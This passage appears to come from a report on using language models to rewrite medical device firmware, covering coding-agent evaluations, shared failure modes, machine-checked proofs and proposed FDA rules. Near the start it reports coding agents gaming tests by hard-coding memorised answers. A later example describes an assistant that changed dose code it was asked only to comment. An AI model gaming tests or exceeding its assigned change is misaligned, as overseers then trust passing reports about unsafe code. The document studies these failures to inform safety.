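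Some of the gap comes from ordinary mistakes, such as writing two sound features that do not work together. Some comes from cheating, as when an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mostly looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. The distinction matters little for safety, because in both cases the test report looks nearly perfect and the program does not work.

Clear requirements seem to make coding agents less likely to hard-code answers, a more blatant way of gaming tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents of 2025 and found hard-coded answers in 0 to 2.1% of clearly specified problems, but in 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones. There were only a handful of ambiguous problems, but the result still suggests that extensive testing may not protect a company whose specification is vague.

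### Errors that the code and its tests share

A company can hide some tests from the agent that writes the code, but this does not help if the tests and the code contain the same mistake. The best evidence on shared mistakes is still Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

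Every version then ran on the same million inputs, and the average version failed on about 700 of them. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at the measured rates, this would have happened about 130 times.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained mathematically why this should be expected. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. The probability that two versions, written separately, both fail on a random input is

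P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, the rate of double failures would equal only the first term. Suppose that 1% of inputs are tricky, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. With independent failures, both versions would fail together once in a million inputs, but the true rate is once in 10,000.

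The formula assumes that the programmers work separately. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures in the 1986 experiment to similar readings of an ambiguous specification and to similar designs and reasoning. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds shared training and reference material. Two programs from the same language model share nearly all of these influences.

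About 13% of Sonnet 5.5's single attempts were insecure, and six of the 48 tasks accounted for nearly all the insecure programs. On each of those six tasks, the agent produced five insecure results in a row. If each attempt had failed independently, the chance of this on a given task would have been less than 1 in 25,000. Running the agent again and comparing the results would have found almost none of the insecure programs.

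If a model writes the tests after the code, the tests can inherit the code's errors. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls this misguidance. For example, given a pump program that delivers a repeated order, the model may treat this as the intended behavior and write a test that requires it. The paper proposes having the model first describe what the code should do, then write tests from the description without seeing the code. That should help with slips in the code, but the description comes from the same faulty program and may include the fault. The requirements that regulations already oblige a device maker to write are a better source for the tests, provided that a person wrote them or checked them carefully.

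Zhao and colleagues separated the work more strictly when they built their simulator. One agent wrote the model of each component, and another wrote the tests without access to that code. The second agent also ran existing drivers against the new model. Other people had written these drivers, which were already used on real hardware. A language model from a different company then checked both agents' work. Language models from different companies still learn from much of the same public code, so they may share some errors. The drivers and the physical boards were the most independent evidence, because neither came from a language model interpreting the same specification.

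### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker avoids many of these problems because its result does not depend on how anyone found the proof. The developer first writes a formal specification, which states in logic what the code must do, such as keep within an hourly limit on insulin. The model then writes the code, with notes stating what is always true at key points. A verification program turns the code and notes into mathematical statements and tries to prove them. If it fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten can still produce a sound program, since the checker rejects the wrong attempts.

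How often models produce verified code depends heavily on the language. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported in *A benchmark for vericoding* that ready-made models produced verified code for 82% of specifications in Dafny, a language designed for automated proof. The rate was 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a general proof language. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures are best read as a lower limit. Most firmware is written in C, which is harder to verify.

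*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), an early study, applied a proof tool and a MISRA checker to a few car modules that language models had written. The tools work the same way whoever wrote the code. In several cases the models kept to the required interface, but the researchers classed the versions of one module as not verified because the checker reported MISRA violations. The human-written version had the same problem once the checker also read the shared files that the module includes. The study covered too few modules to give a useful success rate.

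A proof covers only what is in the specification. If nobody specified how to handle repeated orders, a program with the double-dose fault can still pass verification. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), which studies tests rather than proofs, concludes that writing a correct specification still requires a person.

Dangerous behaviour can also come from parts of a system that nobody thought to include in a proof. *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (2025) describes a Tandem iPhone app that drained the battery of the insulin pump it controlled, causing the pump to shut down early. Users reported 224 injuries. A proof that the pump calculated every dose correctly would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how often the two devices used power.

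### Faults that models find and people miss

Models also check code that people wrote. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition used agents to audit solutions that open-source projects had accepted. One agent found a security flaw that the maintainers had missed, and a person confirmed it before the company reported it. This is a single case from a company with a product to sell, and it doesn't show how many flaws the agents missed or how many false alarms people had to dismiss.

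Sun and colleagues asked agents to review insecure code that the same agents had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A separate review step is therefore worth having and takes little effort. But it would have missed about three in ten of these flaws, and the researchers tested only programs that they already knew were vulnerable.

Who decides when to run the check also matters. Zinovyeva and colleagues gave nine AUMOVIO engineers an assistant that could write, edit and verify code. They let the engineers start verification themselves at any time, reasoning that a model is poorly suited to judge whether its own code needs further checking. In a two-week trial, the engineers used verification more than any other tool, and they also used it on code they had written themselves.

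### Applying the results to medical devices

No published study appears to have tested model-written code in the firmware of a medical device on the market, though companies may have unpublished results. The closest published medical case is *Formally Verified Code Synthesis for Structured Data Translation* (2026), in which a language model writes code for a vehicle that carries medical devices and a theorem prover checks it. The code translates each device's data into a standard format for health records. An error could mislead a doctor, but the code does not control a pump or a pacemaker.

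The percentages from other software do not apply directly to medical devices. Pacemakers and defibrillators contain 80,000 to 100,000 lines of code, while the tasks in EmbedGym were small. SpecBench included programs of that size, and its gaps were largest in them, but its agents worked without the engineers, reviews and hazard analysis that a device maker must have. A laboratory failure rate therefore probably overestimates the faults that would reach patients.

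The kinds of mistakes the agents made are more likely to carry over to medical devices than the rates at which they made them. An agent writing device firmware could still copy an unsafe pattern from old code, test only normal inputs or write tests that repeat its own misreading. Copying unsafe patterns may be an even greater risk for device makers, since they often keep firmware in use for many years.

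A manufacturer could run the missing experiment without selling the generated firmware. It would give a model the requirements for a pump that has been on the market for a decade, then test the resulting program under the conditions that triggered each fault in the company's complaint and recall files. The tests would show which of the old errors the model repeated. The company would still have to look for new errors without a list to work from.

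## Proposals for regulating machine-generated firmware

FDA guidance contains little about what a manufacturer should tell the agency after using a language model to rebuild an old pump's firmware. The ordinary duties still apply, but the guidance on software submissions and on validating software tools leaves open whether reviewers should ask for different evidence when a model wrote the program. The UK regulator, Europe's notified bodies and the committee revising IEC 62304 decide separately and could reach different answers.

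Much of the public argument comes from companies that sell regulatory advice, device development or testing tools, and they have a commercial interest in the positions they take. They disagree mainly about whether regulators should care who or what wrote the firmware, and about when regulators should receive the evidence.

### The same evidence whoever wrote the code

Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues in detail for ignoring whether a person or a model wrote a device's code. "Vibe coding" is the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the model's code with little or no editing. Many regulatory consultants consider code that no person has read, sometimes called dark code, unfit for a medical device. Innolitics replies that no code, including a human programmer's, complies with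 the rules without supporting evidence.

The consultancy points to earlier methods that many people expected the FDA to reject. Agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles, is now common in cleared devices because IEC 62304 requires activities such as design and testing but sets no schedule for them. In December 2025 the FDA cleared AccurECG, a heart-signal program that its maker had rewritten in a different programming language. The predicate was a version in the old language. These precedents are good evidence that the FDA will accept unfamiliar methods, but weaker evidence about safety, since agile teams still had programmers who could explain their code.

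Innolitics calls its method "wrap, don't rewrite". In its hypothetical example, cardiologists with no training in programming have used a model to write a program that looks for early heart failure in recordings from a wearable monitor. The program works on their test data, but it has no documentation or error handling and relies on unchecked libraries. Innolitics would keep the program and proceed as follows:

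1. **Boundary.** Engineers treat the program as a black box. With the cardiologists, they write down what data it accepts, what it produces, and how accurate and fast it must be.
2. **Hazards.** They work out what would happen if the data were corrupt, the program raised a false alarm or a doctor misread the result, and choose a safeguard for each case. Some safeguards belong outside the program. The wearable monitor could check its own signal, for example.
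3. **Wrapper.** They write new code around the program that rejects bad input, catches crashes, and checks that each result falls within expected limits before a doctor sees it.
4. **Components.** They list every outside library, look for known vulnerabilities, replace insecure libraries and remove duplicate code that the model wrote.
5. **Verification.** They test normal, extreme and failing conditions, and link each requirement to a safeguard and a passing test.

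For its own work with coding agents, Innolitics also recommends writing the specification first, limiting the length and complexity of functions, and having someone review and sign off each change. It sells these services and advertises guaranteed clearance for some AI software.

The method suits the heart program because the wrapper can withhold a doubtful result and the doctor can take another recording. A pump that withholds insulin for several hours, however, can cause ketoacidosis. The wrapper would also let the hypothetical double dose through unless someone had thought of a lost confirmation while analysing the hazards, because the repeated order has the right format, the dose is within limits and nothing crashes. In firmware written in C, the wrapped program could also overwrite the wrapper's memory unless the hardware kept the two separate. Wrapping could work for the formula that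 calculates doses, but it is much less convincing for a whole pump.

StarFish Medical's *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It*, written by two software specialists at the medical device developer, also argues that companies should treat AI-generated code like any other software. They would check it against requirements, review it, run analysis tools on it, control its versions, and test it under stress and with malformed input. In one example, a developer asked an AI assistant only to write comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. The assistant also reactivated an old, disabled line of code that set the result of a dose calculation to zero. A team might easily approve a change to the comments without retesting the dosing.

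StarFish nevertheless recommends that developers discard generated code they do not understand, even if it works. This is stricter than treating generated code like other code, because manufacturers routinely ship operating systems and radio libraries that nobody on the team has read in full. StarFish also wants a trained developer to review all AI output, so in practice its position is close to that of people who want special rules for generated code.

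In SpecBench, coding agents did far worse on hidden tests than on visible ones, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that authorship does not matter. If a model can pass visible tests without meeting the specification, a complete set of passing tests is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears to be. Researchers could test whether authorship matters by giving engineers and a model the same pump requirements, having both produce a full development file, and running both sets of programs through tests that neither had seen. If the files looked equally good but the model's programs failed more often, regulators would have a reason to ask who wrote the code.

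### Extra records and human review

In *When the Code Your AI Wrote Fails a Patient*, Pradeep (2026) argues that a developer who accepts a generated function becomes its author only in name. Pradeep uses the term "shadow code" for software that runs in a product although nobody fully understands its design or has recorded the reasons behind that design. Pradeep's company, BotGauge AI, sells testing software for AI-assisted development.

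Pradeep's main technical point is that tests based on requirements can confirm only what the requirements cover. In one example, a generated function reads data files correctly throughout validation, but in use it silently drops any record with a rare combination of characters, which occurs in 0.01% of real records. The company notices weeks later. The example is plausible, because if a company validated the function on 5,000 typical records, there would be about a 61% chance that none had the combination. But a human programmer could make the same mistake, and the test would be just as likely to miss it.

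Pradeep wants companies to:

- set rules for when developers may use AI assistants
- mark generated code in their version records and review it more thoroughly
- explore how the program behaves outside its specification
- watch the software's behaviour after sale.

Pradeep also worries that nobody will accept responsibility for a failure, and cites a survey by the security company Aikido in which 53% of organisations blamed the security team, 45% the developer and 42% whoever had merged the code. The problem matters less for devices, because the manufacturer is responsible to the FDA for the product however its staff divide the work.

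Some of the sources Pradeep cites, such as the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance and the EU's AI Act, concern AI that runs in the device. Pradeep also warns that AI-generated code can drift as data change. A fixed program keeps the same rules until someone updates it, though a new phone or glucose sensor can expose it to new conditions.

Labeling generated code would still be useful. Recall databases do not record whether a person or a model wrote the code, so only manufacturers that had kept track could compare the faults in each. The label would be hard to apply precisely, because an engineer may rewrite half of a generated function or accept a single suggested line. If the label also brought a heavier regulatory burden, companies would have a reason to edit generated code lightly and call it their own.

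Code written by a person may still lack an explanation. The Therac-25's only programmer, for example, left very little documentation, and StarFish's engineers say that nobody can know all the code in even a small device. Human review is also slow and, as METR found, inconsistent, so the case for extra review is stronger if companies concentrate it on the code that controls doses.

### Proof or analysis of the code

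A regulator could instead ask for evidence about the code that others can check, such as a machine-checked proof or the results of an analysis tool. This approach follows from the National Research Council committee's argument for dependability cases and from the FDA engineers' use of static analysis on infusion pumps. It suits model-written code because nobody has to understand or trust the model.

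The difficulty is deciding what to prove. For example, a pump proven never to deliver more than 15 units of insulin in an hour could still deliver 12 units when the wearer orders 6 for a meal and the confirmation gets lost.

A more useful property would be that the pump delivers each numbered order at most once. To prove it, engineers would have to decide what happens if the power fails halfway through an order. If the pump delivers the insulin before it records the order number, it may have no record of the delivery and accept a repeat of the order. If it records the number first, it may skip the dose. Recording first is usually safer, because the wearer can often correct high glucose over the next few hours, while a large overdose can cause a seizure. The pump would also need to alert the wearer that it may have missed a dose. Somebody who understands diabetes has to choose which step comes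 first before a tool can check that the code follows that choice.

Regulators could limit the cost by requiring proofs only for the part of the firmware that controls or limits delivery, and ordinary static analysis for the rest. This would work only if the company could also show that the rest cannot interfere with the critical part.

The strongest evidence against this approach is the National Research Council committee's own finding that mistaken requirements cause far more failures than coding errors do. Proofs would be more useful if models began to produce more code than engineers could review.

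### Lighter review before sale, closer monitoring after it

The FDA has raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards, though only for devices that run generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and that the company must pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. In November 2024, Innolitics proposed an example of a testing system, which it offers to build, to an FDA advisory committee. A language model would generate test cases resembling each hospital's patients, and software would compare the device's answers with the expected ones every night.

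The FDA already has a pilot programme along these lines. According to MedTech Dive, the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target*. She notes that FDA guidance has long allowed data gathered after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She suggests that if the FDA accepts it for generative AI, it might do the same for other kinds of device.

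The value of monitoring a pump depends on what the company measures. Suppose 100,000 wearers each take four mealtime doses a day, and a fault doubles one dose in a million. A double dose would then occur about once every two and a half days. If the pump's software automatically compared each ordered dose with the motor's movement, the company could learn of the fault within days. If it then took a month to correct the firmware, about 12 people would receive a double dose in that time, and probably no more than one would suffer serious harm.

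If the company waited for adverse-event reports, the delay would be much longer. A fault this common would seriously injure about seven people a year. If people reported a tenth of those injuries, the first report would arrive after about 16 months on average, and roughly ten people would have been seriously injured by then.

Automatic checks catch a rare fault quickly only when many people are exposed to it. A cautious company might release the firmware to 1,000 wearers first, but this group would take only 4,000 doses a day, and the same fault would appear about once in 250 days. The check must also be independent of the fault. If the delivery code and the log share a mistake, the log may show one dose when the motor has delivered two. This monitoring also would not detect a security weakness until an attacker used it.

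This trade-off depends on manufacturers reporting promptly, and Everhart and colleagues found many late reports, including on infusion pumps. A company must produce evidence before it can sell a device, but it has less reason to hurry once it has customers and income. Some evidence also suggests that AI-enabled devices with less clinical evidence have more recalls.

The trade-off makes most sense for a treatment that patients need soon, because a long review can also harm them. It makes little sense for a firmware rewrite that gives the wearer nothing new.

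### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It covers devices that run generative AI during use, not devices whose ordinary code an AI wrote. The FDA describes it as a basis for discussion. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not propose a policy change or state what evidence future submissions must contain. Policy could take a long time to follow. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

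The FDA starts with risk, which it places on two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts:

- It gives information without recommending an action, such as a risk score for heart disease.
- It directs someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
- It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely on its own.

The other axis measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Innolitics gives several of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash is low risk. Advice on adjusting background insulin is high risk, although the software only gives information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

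The FDA would judge how directive the output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the risk. It is considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier than software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to spot a mistake. Wrong warnings also count as a risk, because sending everyone to an emergency department does harm. Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, reasoning that less supervision makes harm from a wrong output more likely.

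A company would show the device's competence in two stages before sale. The first is benchmarking, which means running the device through many standard tests outside patient care. The FDA suggests ten elements in four groups, and a company would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk.

| Group | What the benchmarks would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognises emergencies, keeps to its intended purpose when users try to push it further, and admits uncertainty |
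| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering of information, calculations such as doses by weight, and clear communication |
| Generalisability | Whether answers stay consistent across repeated runs and rewordings, and across groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Whether a device that carries out several steps plans safely, notices errors in its tools and consults a person before an irreversible action |

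The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA lists five methods in rising order of rigour. A company could run the device on past patients' data, or on live data without anyone acting on its output (shadow deployment). It could have trained actors play patients, or have clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases. The most rigorous method is a prospective study, sometimes with randomisation, which the FDA does not expect to need for every device.

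*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA has traditionally relied on testing software with a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The agency wants a new approach for generative AI because it says the range may be "too large for such testing to be practical". It would evaluate the finished device as the company intends people to use it, not the underlying model by itself. Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also thinks the FDA should first have explained how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary, because a company needs requirements before it can set a pass mark.

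After sale, the company could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watch for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that changes are a particular concern because another company may own the underlying foundation model and update it without the manufacturer's involvement. The FDA is considering several ways to control changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own records to advance authorisation, and PCCPs are one option.

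The FDA also suggests voluntary master files for foundation models. A developer would confidentially send the agency details such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective. The FDA recognises that model developers may have little incentive to take part.

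### Ideas that would transfer to fixed firmware

The FDA's argument about impractical testing also applies to firmware. Fixed firmware accepts a limited set of inputs, but that set can still be enormous. If a glucose sensor sends a whole number from 40 to 400 mg/dL every five minutes, a single day's 288 readings could form more than 10⁷³⁶ different sequences, before counting meals or lost messages. No company could test them all, but engineers can read fixed code, divide the readings into ranges that it handles in the same way, and sometimes prove a property for every sequence. They cannot yet do this for a large language model, so clinical benchmarks are a more natural substitute for exhaustive testing of these models.

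Judging the finished device would be easy to apply to machine-generated firmware, because the FDA already does this with pumps. Scaling the evidence to the risk would also be easy to apply. An automated pump acts largely by itself and can cause severe harm, so it would sit in the riskiest corner of the grid whether a person or a model wrote its code. The grid would therefore not help the FDA decide whether a model-written program needs more evidence than a human-written one for the same pump.

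Shared benchmarks could be valuable if they used simulated pump faults instead of questions about medicine. Regulators could maintain a common set of faults, including lost messages, low batteries, clock changes and repeated orders, and test every manufacturer's firmware against them. The FDA's concern about public benchmarks would also apply here, since the tests may be in a model's training data. The agency would have to keep some of the tests secret and replace them regularly.

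The FDA would also want the experts who grade a device's answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. According to Innolitics, this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A similar rule for firmware would stop a company from using the model that wrote the code to approve it, although another company's model might make some of the same mistakes.

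Shadow deployment may be the most useful idea for a firmware rewrite that should leave the pump's behaviour unchanged. Old glucose records are normally a poor test of a new dosing program, but here both programs should choose the same dose whenever they receive the same history. The company could therefore feed the new program the glucose readings and the record of insulin delivered, and investigate every difference between the two programs' doses. With 10,000 wearers, it could compare nearly three million decisions a day without changing anybody's treatment.

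After 30 days with no differences, the rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below about 1 in 29 million decisions. The real limit would be looser because one wearer's decisions are not independent. Comparing doses would not test how the new code handles the motor, the battery or radio messages unless those parts also ran on real hardware. It would also miss any mistake the new program repeated from the old one. Even so, the comparison would give much stronger evidence than a small clinical trial about whether the dosing calculation has changed.

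The ideas for monitoring a changing model transfer less well. Repeating a benchmark on the same firmware would give almost the same result, so there is little point unless the phone, sensor or another connected part has changed. An update to the coding model cannot alter pumps already in use, though it could affect the next release. A master file might give manufacturers useful information about a coding model's training data and known weaknesses. They could use it as supporting evidence when validating the tool, like information from any other software supplier, but they would still have to check the code.

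### Disagreement over the FDA's approach

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that respondents included patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

Provider groups want device makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is even stronger for pump firmware, because a doctor can compare a chatbot's advice with a patient's records but has no practical way to check the code inside a pump.

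Business groups are more worried about rigid rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes for thinking about risk, but objects to using them as an unofficial classification system that decides a device's route to market. It wants clear criteria and worked examples, because two companies could place similar devices in different parts of the grid. It also warns that abrupt boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the actual risk. A legal category for AI-generated code would create the same incentive.

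The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing for each task a device must perform. This is already the normal approach for firmware, so the dispute has little bearing on it. The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it.

Device manufacturers have resisted broad monitoring duties before. In comments on an earlier FDA consultation, reported by Healthcare Dive, the trade group AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for checking designs and monitoring devices after sale. It warned that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. RAPS reports that AdvaMed also doubted whether outside laboratories would understand generative AI products well enough to judge them. The FDA now asks whether independent organisations could run benchmarks or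 maintain test data, so AdvaMed is likely to raise that objection again. Manufacturers would welcome less review before sale but may oppose the monitoring meant to replace it, which is a weakness in the proposed trade.

The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to carry out these proposals. Lenz thinks the proposals for evidence before sale fit existing processes, while those for monitoring may need new authority and perhaps changes to the quality rules. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors, and a device allowed on the market for showing clinical competence starts to resemble a doctor.

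Pump firmware raises fewer of these doubts. It does not do a doctor's work as a chatbot might, and the special controls for insulin dosing programs already allow the FDA to require data after sale where it considers them necessary. Reducing the evidence required before sale would be harder to justify, because Congress wrote the tests for clearance and approval into law. The FDA has some freedom over what evidence to accept, but a pump cleared through 510(k) must still be as safe and effective as its predicate.
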